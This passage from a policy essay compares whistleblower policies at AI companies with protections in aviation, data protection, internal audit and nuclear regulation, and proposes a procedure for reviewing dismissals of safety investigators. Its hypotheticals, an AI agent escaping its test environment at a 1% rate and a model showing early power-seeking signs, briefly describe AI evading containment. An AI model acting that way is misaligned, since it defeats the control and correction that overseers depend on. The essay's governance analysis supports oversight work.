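In late 2025 the institute found no public policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though Alibaba, in its code of ethics, tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. AIWI said Mistral had published nothing or only fragments.

### How outsiders scored the policies

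AIWI measured OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU Whistleblower Directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Its reviewers, who included a scholar who led work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, made 13 recommendations. AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. OpenAI said it had started the revision before receiving AIWI's findings, so AIWI may not have caused all the changes.

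The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade companies in six areas. Three of the four indicators for governance concern whistleblowing: how public the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The experts chose their own weights. A separate score out of 10 measures the policy's provisions on AI safety.

| Company | Governance grade, July 2026 | AI safety provisions | Policy public by January 2026? |
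|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 10 | Partly |
| OpenAI | C | 6 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 9 | No |
| Meta | D+ | 8 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0 | No |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | F | 0 | No |

Google DeepMind and Meta scored higher on safety provisions than OpenAI, even though OpenAI is the only one of the three whose policy is public. The institute relied partly on companies' survey answers, which it says it can't verify. xAI said in 2025 that its policy covered pressure to suppress safety concerns, but it didn't return the 2026 survey and scored 0. The scores for unpublished policies are therefore less reliable than OpenAI's.

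The four criteria behind the safety score cover protection for someone who reports a problem, such as the suppression of test results, but not for the person who ran the test. Anthropic's 10 is therefore no evidence that its investigators are safe. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's autumn dismissals.

A good policy may also be badly applied, so an investigator would learn more from published results or a staff survey than from more policy text. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks companies to publish results as well as rules, including how many reports they received and what share of the people who made them later left the company. No leading AI company does this regularly, though AIWI says that Anthropic once gave some figures informally. The institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least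 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### Whether the policy binds the company

AIWI warns that an anti-retaliation policy creates no enforceable right unless the company clearly says it does. It adds that American technology companies usually have employees sign a statement that their employment is at will. In *Guz v. Bechtel*, the California Supreme Court said that such a statement doesn't always settle the matter but that courts can't ignore it. A dismissed investigator could argue that the policy was an implied promise, though she might well lose.

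SB 53 offers another way to enforce the promise if it is part of the company's framework under that law. But Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents. The RSP's promise to protect people who report concerns may therefore have no legal force unless those documents also include it.

Even an unenforceable policy can be useful in court. If a company promised to check for conflicts of interest and then let the accused executive run the inquiry, a jury may doubt the company's stated reason for a dismissal. The company may try to withhold the inquiry's records as confidential legal advice, and AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that would prevent this.

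AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, partly because 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, since most people report internally first and a company can't punish a report it doesn't know about, but the advice is still sound. An investigator with bargaining power should also ask for the ban on retaliation to be written into her employment contract, with wording that covers investigating as well as reporting.

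## Giving investigators protected status: rules from aviation, data protection and internal audit

An investigator whose contract bans retaliation still has to prove why she lost her job. Some industries protect the post instead, by limiting what managers may do to whoever holds it. Aircraft manufacturers, companies that handle personal data and firms with internal auditors all employ people to look for problems in their own company, and each industry protects them differently. Motive still matters to some degree under all of these protections, but under some it matters very little.

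### Employees who act for the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its inspection of new airliners to the companies that build them. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) explains that the agency authorizes qualified employees of a manufacturer to do certification work on its behalf, provided they act independently of the company's commercial goals. These employees form the company's organization designation authorization (ODA) unit. Like an AI safety investigator, a member of the unit works for the company whose product she may have to reject.

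Congress strengthened protection for delegated employees after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House Transportation Committee investigated and cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees surveyed had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

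In December 2020 Congress passed section 44742 of Title 49, the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. It forbids supervisors at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and it defines interference in two ways:

- "Blatant or egregious statements or behavior, such as harassment, beratement, or threats", if a reasonable person would conclude that they were meant to improperly influence or prejudice how the member does her duties.
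- Other duties or activities that conflict with her work for the FAA.

Under the first definition, the test is how the supervisor's conduct would look to a reasonable person, so the FAA doesn't have to establish what he intended. The second definition doesn't mention intent. If an AI law used the same words, a vice president who gave an investigator a coding project due the same week as her incident report might be interfering, even if he had forgotten about the report.

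But the words "blatant or egregious" may not cover a vice president who calmly asks her to "take another look" five times. A polite dismissal doesn't fit the definition well either, so a dismissed unit member would probably have to rely on aviation's separate whistleblower law, which requires her to show that a report contributed to the dismissal.

The reporting rules are stricter. A unit member must promptly report interference to an office that the manufacturer designates. That office must investigate, then tell the FAA about the report, what it found and what the manufacturer did, even if the manufacturer concludes that nothing improper happened.

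An individual supervisor who breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of at most $1,100, before adjustments for inflation, under the general penalty provision that section 44742 refers to. An executive might worry more about an FAA record showing that he had bullied a safety inspector.

### The penalties against Boeing

Boeing already faced allegations of this kind of pressure when Congress acted. The FAA (2021) announced $6.6 million in penalties against the company, including $1.21 million to settle two cases alleging that Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

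On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed another $3,139,319 in fines, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with applicable standards. The fines also covered hundreds of quality violations at two factories, some of them connected with the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. The agency gave only a single total, so the share for the alleged pressure isn't public.

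Firstpost reported that Boeing at first said it was reviewing the proposed fine and had adopted a safety and quality plan the year before. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the public learned this only in September, from a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

The FAA didn't say whether the person who applied the pressure was a supervisor. If he was an ordinary colleague, section 44742 wouldn't cover him, but FAA regulations separately require the company to protect the unit from interference. An AI company copying the aviation rule should cover colleagues too, since a product manager trying to meet a launch date can pressure investigators without supervising them.

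Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing, called the fine a cost of doing business. He has a point, since an airline pays about $50 million for one 737 MAX and the FAA said it had already imposed the legal maximum. The agency's more serious power is to withdraw the authority it delegates to manufacturers. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and restored the authority to certify both that model and the 787 in July 2026, as Infobae reported. A manufacturer that loses this authority must wait for government inspectors before it can deliver a finished aircraft.

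### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who deals with the regulator and monitors whether the company obeys privacy law. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one. Under Article 38(3), the company may not instruct the officer on how to carry out her tasks or dismiss or penalize her for performing them, and she reports directly to the highest level of management.

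The ban on instructions would protect a safety investigator's inquiry, because nobody could tell her what to find or to leave the May logs alone. Leadership could still reject her finding and go ahead with the launch, because she, like a data protection officer, would only advise and monitor.

The ban on dismissing a data protection officer is weaker than it looks, because it covers only dismissal "for performing" her tasks, so the employer's motive matters again. A leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). LH became head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both jobs.

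German law goes further than the GDPR. If a company is required to have a data protection officer, it can end her employment only for "just cause", meaning facts so serious that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep her through her notice period. The protection lasts for a year after she leaves the post. Leistritz did not have just cause, so LH won in the lower courts. The company's appeal depended on whether a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

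The Court of Justice read the GDPR as protecting a data protection officer, whether an employee or an outside contractor, against any decision that ends her duties, puts her at a disadvantage or penalizes her, if the decision relates to her tasks. It held that countries may add stricter rules, but not rules that stop a company from dismissing an officer who has lost the necessary professional qualities or doesn't do the job properly.

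The German Federal Labour Court then applied the strict rule and found it a proportionate burden on employers, according to the court's own summary (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2022). Leistritz therefore had to justify ending LH's employment, and a reorganization wasn't enough. LH didn't have to prove that the company was punishing her. Bird & Bird, a law firm, read the ruling as a sign that the court didn't want to weaken Germany's employee-friendly approach.

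In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the same EU court held that extra protection must not keep a data protection officer in the post if they can't act independently. FC chaired the works council, which represents employees, at a German company called X-FAB. In 2015 he also became data protection officer for the company and its German affiliates. They removed him as officer in December 2017, at the request of the state's data protection authority, because the two roles might conflict. The court held that an officer can't also have duties that involve deciding why and how the company processes personal data, since the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions.

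FC won twice in the German courts before losing at the Bundesarbeitsgericht, the federal labour court. Its *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023) explains that a works council helps decide how it will use employees' data, so its chair usually can't also be the data protection officer. The case concerned his post as officer, not his employment.

| Reason for removing the officer | The GDPR alone | With Germany's extra protection |
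|---|---|---|
| She reported a violation that embarrassed management | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The company is outsourcing her work | Lawful, if that is the real reason | Not enough to end her employment |
| She is no longer qualified, or doesn't do the job properly | Lawful | Lawful with just cause |
| Her other duties create a conflict of interests | Lawful | Usually lawful to remove her from the post |

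At an AI company, the conflict rule would exclude some obvious candidates for protected status. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the chief executive what to release, so he would be reviewing a decision he had helped to make. The protection would suit an investigator who makes recommendations but has no role in approving decisions.

### Internal auditors

An internal audit team checks whether a company's systems for managing risk work, and reports to the board instead of to the executives it checks. Under the profession's rules, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board should approve the team's mandate, plan and budget. It should also meet the team's head, the chief audit executive, regularly without senior management present, and ask both the chief audit executive and senior management whether anyone has restricted the team's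 scope, access or resources.

The board's control over who holds the post matters most for independence. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* lists appointing the head of internal audit among the board's duties in the 2023 draft. Under the final standards, the board authorizes both the appointment and the removal. If the post is vacant, the board should name an interim head. A chief executive therefore can't dismiss the head of internal audit without the board's authorization and leave the post vacant until after a launch.

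However, the standards don't limit the board's reasons for removing the chief audit executive. Directors who trust the chief executive can vote for removal because of an audit report, even if the report was excellent. The protection also mainly covers the head of the team. If a vice president wants to get rid of a junior auditor, her best defense is that he can't dismiss her boss.

The institute also cannot force a board to cooperate. If the board refuses one of these conditions, the chief audit executive has to explain the likely damage and discuss alternatives. If they still disagree, she should put the board's reasons in writing and make them available to the outside assessor who reviews the team's quality. This is a modest sanction, but directors may not want their refusal on record.

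### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that these developers should set up internal audit teams, which none of them seemed to have when he wrote. His main argument is that boards may be misinformed, because most directors work part time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An executive in charge of risk would report how dangerous a model is, and internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report.

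Schuett suggests that auditors could look for dangers a company never tests for, challenge researchers who play down a worrying result, and check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only formally. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could tell the auditors, who could tell the board, without any secrets leaving the company. He acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

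Schuett acknowledges three drawbacks. Executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Audits also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit would have found flaws that might have added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company.

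In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to set up such a team: hiring auditors, outsourcing the work, and combining an in-house chief with outside specialists. They favor the combination because the chief can keep the most sensitive material inside the company while the specialists add expertise and credibility. They also warn that a researcher who moves into audit should wait before reviewing controls she recently designed.

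The cheapest option Gomez and colleagues describe, auditing how a company makes decisions, is the most useful here. It costs less and disrupts less than auditing the company's models because it relies mainly on interviews and documents. They include override controls in the audit's scope. An auditor could check whether the finding in each of the last ten overrides reached the decision-maker unchanged, and who took over the open inquiries after each of the last ten transfers.

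The researcher investigating the escaped model works on safety and would not be an internal auditor. The auditors would check whether the company had let her do her work properly. To protect her directly, the board would have to give her some of the chief audit executive's status.

### The three models compared

| | Aviation, section 44742 | Data protection, Article 38(3) | Internal audit standards |
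|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Members of an airliner manufacturer's ODA unit | The data protection officer, whether employee or contractor | Mainly the chief audit executive |
| Who chooses them | The company selects, and the FAA must approve | The company | The board |
| Which acts the rule covers | Supervisors' threats or harassment, and conflicting duties | Instructions about her tasks, and dismissal or penalties for performing them | Removal without the board's authorization |
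| Who enforces it | The FAA | Data protection authorities and national courts | The board, with some outside review |
| Main cost to the company | Late deliveries, fines and possibly losing the delegation | A post that is hard to cut, especially in Germany | Salaries and slower decisions |

Who is appointed may matter as much as how well they are protected, because a company that expects trouble can appoint someone agreeable and then protect them thoroughly. The aviation rule deals with this best, because federal law forbids the FAA to let a manufacturer approve its own unit members. The GDPR requires only that the company choose someone with the right expertise and no conflict of interests.

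Enforcement varies just as much. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on data protection officers. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $400 million, more than 100 times what Boeing paid. Regulators rarely impose anything close to the maximum, but the threat of a large fine gives a data protection officer more leverage than an auditor has.

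German law protects investigators best, while the aviation rule does more to expose pressure on those who still have their jobs. If an AI company could copy only one provision, I would choose the German requirement of just cause for dismissal, limited to investigators with an open inquiry. It covers dismissals for which management has a plausible excuse, where protection is most needed.

### What a company can adopt without a new law

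A board can adopt most of the internal audit model by resolution. It could give its safety committee sole power to appoint or remove the head of safety investigations and approve her budget, and allow the committee to meet her without executives present. At OpenAI, for example, the board could take over leadership's power to appoint the Safety Advisory Group.

The same board can repeal the resolution a year later, perhaps just when an investigator needs its protection. A large developer could make repeal harder by putting the rule in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow. Directors could still weaken the rule, but they would have to publish the change and justify it.

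A contract can copy parts of the GDPR and German models. The company could promise a named investigator that nobody will tell her what to conclude, that she will have no conflicting duties while an inquiry is open, and that it will dismiss her only for serious misconduct, incompetence or a conflict of interest. The contract should require the company to prove its reason for dismissing her, since otherwise she would again have to prove its motive.

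A contract can't easily guarantee an investigator her job. California courts can't enforce an employment contract by ordering the employer to keep someone on, so she would usually win money instead. Suppose the contract promises two years' pay and immediate vesting of her shares if the company dismisses her without cause. If she earns $400,000 a year and has $2.5 million in unvested shares, dismissing her would cost the company $3.3 million. That is much more than a $10,000 statutory penalty, but a launch delay might cost far more.

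Some protections need a law. A company can't fine its own vice president on the government's behalf, and it can't give a regulator the power to approve investigators. Only a statute could make a dismissal void, as German law does. Voluntary measures also miss the companies that most need them, because leaders who intend to bury findings won't adopt rules that would stop them. Schuett reaches a similar conclusion about internal audit and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

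Europe already has part of such a rule. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking their handling of severe risks and to report the results to the board. The Code doesn't specify who does the checking or give that person tenure.

### Objections

The most common worry is that protected status will keep bad investigators in their jobs. In *Leistritz*, the referring German court noted a minority view that strict protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep a data protection officer for a long time once appointed. LH, the officer in that case, had held the post for less than six months when the company gave her notice. German law also gives an employer only two weeks to act after learning of misconduct. If the employer gives ordinary notice instead of dismissing the officer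 immediately, the dismissal is invalid even if there was just cause.

An AI company doesn't need to copy all of that. It could give an investigator protected status when the board's safety committee opens an inquiry, and end it three months after she submits her report. The committee should control when an inquiry opens and when the report is due, because otherwise an investigator who expects to lose her job could open an inquiry or prolong one to stay protected. Protecting a poor investigator by mistake would then be fairly cheap. Keeping her on $400,000 a year for nine extra months costs $300,000. A bad report could cost far more, but the committee can appoint a second investigator without dismissing the first.

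Another objection is that protected status divides responsibility. If nobody may instruct the investigator, it's unclear who answers for an inquiry that takes too long or reaches a foolish conclusion. Engineers may also decide that safety is now the investigator's responsibility rather than theirs. The GDPR and the audit model both leave responsibility with the company. The data protection officer monitors and the auditor reports, but the people who build the product remain responsible for its risks. Responsibility is harder to assign in aviation, since a unit member makes some decisions for the FAA while working for Boeing. I think AI companies should follow the GDPR and the audit model, and let an executive overrule a protected investigator as long as the executive can't edit the finding.

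The lack of a regulator is the hardest problem to solve. A unit member at Boeing has the FAA's backing, and a data protection officer can talk to an authority that may inspect the company. An AI investigator in California has no comparable authority. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General can sue, but neither supervises her work or routinely hears about pressure on her. The EU's AI Office comes closer to filling this role, though its powers concern the developer's legal duties, not the investigator's job. A board committee can partly substitute for a regulator if most of its members are independent of management.

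A regulator also sets a standard, which makes interference easier to recognize. By the FAA's account, the Boeing employee had found that an aircraft did not comply with written rules, so asking her to approve it was plainly improper. No government rule specifies how often an AI agent may escape a test environment before it is unfit for release. If an investigator estimates a 1% escape rate and a vice president tells her the estimate sounds too high, he may be bullying her or correcting a mistake. A precise safety framework would help because, if it requires 400 test tasks and he presses her to sign off after 200, he is asking her to certify falsely that the requirement was met.

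## Reviewing a proposed dismissal before it takes effect

Protected status shouldn't save a safety investigator's job if she commits misconduct while her inquiry is open. But the people she is investigating may welcome the excuse to remove her. The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for decades, and some plant operators have a panel review a proposed dismissal before it takes effect.

### The nuclear rules

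The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, and its retaliation rule, 10 CFR 50.7, applies to their operators and contractors. *Employee protection* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) bars an employer from dismissing an employee, or worsening her pay or conditions, because she reported a possible violation of nuclear law to the company or the NRC, refused to take part in one, or testified about the rules. It also protects an employee who is about to help with any of these activities. A dismissed employee has 180 days to ask the Labor Department for her job back, and the NRC can fine the company or revoke its license. The employer can still discipline an employee who reported a violation if it has a legitimate reason.

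The NRC also expects employers to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation, though no regulation requires one. NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests that senior managers review some employment actions before they take effect. The managers would check whether the usual elements of a retaliation claim are present, whether the supervisor who wants the action shows "unnecessary urgency", and whether the action conflicts with the employee's earlier performance reviews.

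In 2009, the NRC ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility with three nuclear plants, to adopt such a review, but managers at its Watts Bar plant failed to carry it out from November 2014 to August 2016, according to the NRC's *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2017). TVA then created an Executive Review Board, chaired by a vice president or someone more senior, to review unpaid suspensions, dismissals for cause, forced layoffs and "no-fault" terminations. TVA agreed to consider how each of these might affect colleagues' willingness to speak up, even if the employee had never raised a concern, and to undergo three years of outside audits. Southern Nuclear, another operator, has also committed to keeping a review process, according to Nuclear Employer Alert, a legal newsletter.

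### A canceled assignment at St. Lucie

On March 13, 2017, a supervisor for Framatome, a contractor at Florida Power & Light's St. Lucie plant, filed a safety report about a requirement that his team wear several dosimeters, which measure radiation. In *St. Lucie Retaliation Violation*, Meindertsma recounts that a vice president at the utility called Framatome the next day. Within days Framatome had canceled the supervisor's next assignment, at another plant. The companies denied retaliating and argued that he had lost no work time. The NRC replied that a reasonable person would see the cancellation as materially adverse.

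The NRC proposed a $232,000 fine for the utility and barred the vice president from NRC-licensed work for five years (NRC, 2019). He had given the company a journal with entries about the dispute, supposedly from early 2017. A forensic test in January 2019 indicated that the entries were less than a year old. The NRC concluded that he had deliberately supplied inaccurate information to avoid punishment. The utility said it wouldn't contest the fine, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A worker is fired after raising a health and safety concern*, so no judge reviewed the NRC's reasoning.

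### What the TVA panel didn't settle

TVA's Executive Review Board faced a harder case in 2018. Beth Wetzel, who worked in nuclear licensing, repeatedly told a vice president that her manager used company procedures to punish people. The manager had already complained that Wetzel and others were undermining her, and had mentioned that Wetzel might have prompted an NRC inspection. TVA's lawyers concluded that Wetzel's accusations were part of a pattern of harassment and recommended dismissing her, and the vice president agreed. The board found that protected activity had played no part in the proposed dismissal, and TVA dismissed her in January 2019.

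NRC staff argued that the legal investigation and the panel were "cover" for retaliation against Wetzel and a colleague, and fined TVA $606,942. In November 2021 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) threw out most of the case. It held that a colleague's complaint, an internal investigation and 83 days of paid leave were not adverse actions under the nuclear statute, though it acknowledged a very slow investigation might make paid leave unlawful. Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021) notes that the order also limits protection to activity that "definitively and specifically" concerns safety.

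The licensing board called the evidence of retaliation against Wetzel "scant" but left her dismissal for a hearing. One open question was how far the vice president had influenced the panel, which had relied on his evaluation. He also knew about the complaint that mentioned the NRC inspection. Five days later, NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021) withdrew the whole case, including the fine, so the hearing never took place.

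Nobody therefore decided whether TVA had retaliated, but the case shows two weaknesses that an AI company could avoid. The panel should gather its own facts instead of relying on the manager who wants the dismissal. It also shouldn't include anyone from the office that recommended the dismissal, whereas TVA's panels typically included a representative of the company's lawyers.

### The Labor Department's six questions

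The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the whistleblower provisions of 22 federal laws, including the nuclear one. Its advisory *Recommended Practices for Anti-Retaliation Programs* (2017) suggests six questions for an employer that disciplines someone after she has reported a concern. Four of them, on equal treatment, proportionate sanctions and independent review, overlap with the pretext tests. The other two are whether her report influenced the decision in any way, and whether colleagues could see the punishment as retaliation and, if so, what the company could do about it.

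OSHA also recommends keeping an inquiry into alleged retaliation independent of the company's lawyers if possible, because their duty is to protect the employer.

### A procedure in nine steps

An AI company could combine these models in the procedure below. No law requires this exact procedure, and a small company could use two reviewers instead of a panel.

1. Separate the misconduct inquiry from the people under investigation. Anyone whose decisions she was examining may give evidence but should have no other role. The security team can run an ordinary case, while an outside firm is safer if her inquiry reaches the chief executive. If the panel's main document is a summary by the person she was investigating, this step has failed.

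2. List her recent safety findings, with dates and recipients. A panel that knows nothing about them can't resent them, but it also can't notice that a vice president does. The best compromise is for the people checking the misconduct to work without the list and for the panel to see it. The list should include drafts but not anonymous reports, since nobody should try to work out who wrote those. A list that leaves out the finding most embarrassing to management is a bad sign.

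3. Compare past sanctions. The panel should search at least two years of records for the same conduct, especially by people who had raised no concerns. If nothing matches, it can use the nearest cases and explain the differences. A panel that looks only at the harshest precedents isn't really comparing.

4. Consider lesser measures, such as a warning, supervised contact with outsiders or a temporary move. A move or paid leave is gentler on her than dismissal but can stop the inquiry just as effectively, so either one needs a replacement investigator too. If nobody can explain why a warning wouldn't be enough, the panel hasn't done this step.

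5. Put the reason in writing before deciding. The letter needs the rule, the act, the date and the evidence, but can leave out trade secrets. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they never got such a letter. If the company adds new accusations after she has answered the first ones, it should give her another chance to reply.

6. Let her answer. Two days may be enough for a dispute about one email, while a contested technical file may need a week. She should be able to bring an adviser and see her own messages. The answer must go to people who can still change their minds. A termination letter dated before her reply would show that they couldn't.

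7. Hand over the open investigation with its access intact. As in a reorganisation, a named successor needs the records and the unanswered questions. A colleague will understand the logs sooner, while someone from another department may have less to fear from the same managers. If the successor asks for raw logs and gets summaries, the handover has failed.

8. Tell the board committee before the dismissal takes effect, and attach her answer. The committee could have a veto or just receive notice. It should have a veto if she was investigating senior executives, but notice is probably enough otherwise. If the directors first hear about the dismissal from a journalist, management has skipped this step.

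9. Check the effect on colleagues later. TVA agreed to run short surveys after it had tried to limit the damage from a disputed dismissal. On a team of six, a survey won't be anonymous, so confidential interviews by an outsider would work better. The company should check after one month and again after six. A manager who takes a drop in safety reports as good news may be missing the damage.

### The same leak handled in two ways

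In this hypothetical case, an investigator has spent three weeks investigating an AI agent's escape from its test environment. Ten days ago she told a vice president that monitoring had been off during the test at his request, which breached the company's safety framework. Her report is due on day 40.

On day 1, the security team discovers that the investigator has sent a 30-page file to an outside evaluator. Her written permission covers logs, but four of the pages describe the design of an unreleased model. The security team had already refused her request to share those pages and offered to let the evaluator read them on a company computer instead.

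| Decision | Route to a defensible dismissal | Route to interference |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the misconduct inquiry? | Day 1: the head of security keeps the vice president out, hires an outside firm and alerts the board committee | Day 1: the vice president runs it and says he wants her gone before the report comes out |
| What access does she keep? | Day 1: she can't send files outside the company but can still read the logs | Day 2: the company closes all her accounts, and nobody else reads the logs |
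| What does the panel see? | Day 5: her finding about the monitoring, and records of five earlier leaks | Day 3: a one-page summary by the vice president that mentions neither |
| What does the company tell her? | Day 8: a letter identifies the file, the rule and the evidence, and gives her five days to answer | Day 4: a manager dismisses her by phone for "loss of confidence" |
| What happens to her answer? | Day 13: she says she attached the wrong version, but the file's history shows that she deleted a "do not share" label an hour before sending it | Nobody asks for one |
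| Does the panel consider a warning? | Day 15: yes, but it decides that she leaked deliberately and then lied about it | No |
| Who takes over? | Day 19: after the committee has reviewed the case, the dismissal takes effect and a colleague gets her draft and full access | Day 12: the vice president's deputy gets summaries |
| What does the report find? | Day 40: monitoring was off at the vice president's request | Day 40: a "configuration error" |

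She leaked the same pages and loses her job on both routes. On the first, the company can show that it would have dismissed someone with no safety findings for the same leak. It had given warnings for two accidental leaks and dismissed employees for three deliberate ones. The committee also knew about her accusation against the vice president before the dismissal took effect.

On the second, the company might still win a lawsuit by pointing to those three dismissals. But it didn't know about the deleted label on day 4, so the label can't have been its reason. Evidence an employer discovers after a dismissal usually reduces what it owes the employee without defeating her claim. Whatever a court decides about her job, the vice president interfered with the investigation, because he had her removed to keep his decision out of the report.

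In the first route, if the file's history had supported her story, the panel should have given her a warning, as it had for the other two accidents. Dismissing her anyway would have looked like retaliation, even if the paperwork was careful.

Executives may object that this is slow and leaves a suspected leaker in the building. The first route takes 15 days longer, which costs about $16,000 if she earns $400,000 a year, plus the outside firm's fees. She could still tell the evaluator what she remembers, but she could also do that after a dismissal. Blocking her from sending files removes most of the risk that the company can control.

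### When access must end at once

Suppose instead that security staff see her copying a model's weights to a private drive at midnight. They should close her accounts within minutes, without waiting for a panel. Closing the accounts protects the weights, so the company doesn't need to dismiss her that night and can put her on paid leave while it works through the nine steps.

Cutting access has legal risks of its own. NRC guidance lists denial of access as a possible adverse action. The licensing board's tolerant view of paid leave rested on the wording of the nuclear statute, and other whistleblower laws cover more kinds of retaliation, so an AI company shouldn't assume that paid leave is always safe.

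Some limits would make an emergency cut harder to abuse:

- Two people approve it, neither of whom she is investigating. If there is no time to find them, the security officer on duty acts alone and they review the decision the next morning.
- They cut only the access that the threat requires, record what they saw, and preserve her files and messages.
- Within 24 hours, a stand-in gets the access she had, and the board committee hears about it.
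- The panel reviews the cut within three working days and then weekly, so that a temporary measure can't quietly become permanent.
- If the inquiry loses time, its deadline moves by the same number of days.

The NRC describes a "holding period" in which an employer can keep paying an employee who alleges retaliation, or start paying her again, until the dispute is resolved. The NRC leaves this to the employer and employee. A company could commit to it in advance, at least for investigators with open inquiries.

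The approvers should ask what would happen if they waited until the next day. Cutting off the investigator immediately is justified if the model weights would be gone by then, but if her report would be out, the approvers should look more closely at whoever is asking to cut her off.

The alarm may also be false. She might have been copying the files to a secure drive that the security team had approved and forgotten about. If so, the company should restore her access the same day and, if she agrees, tell her colleagues that it made a mistake. She should be able to see every change anyone made to her draft while she was locked out.
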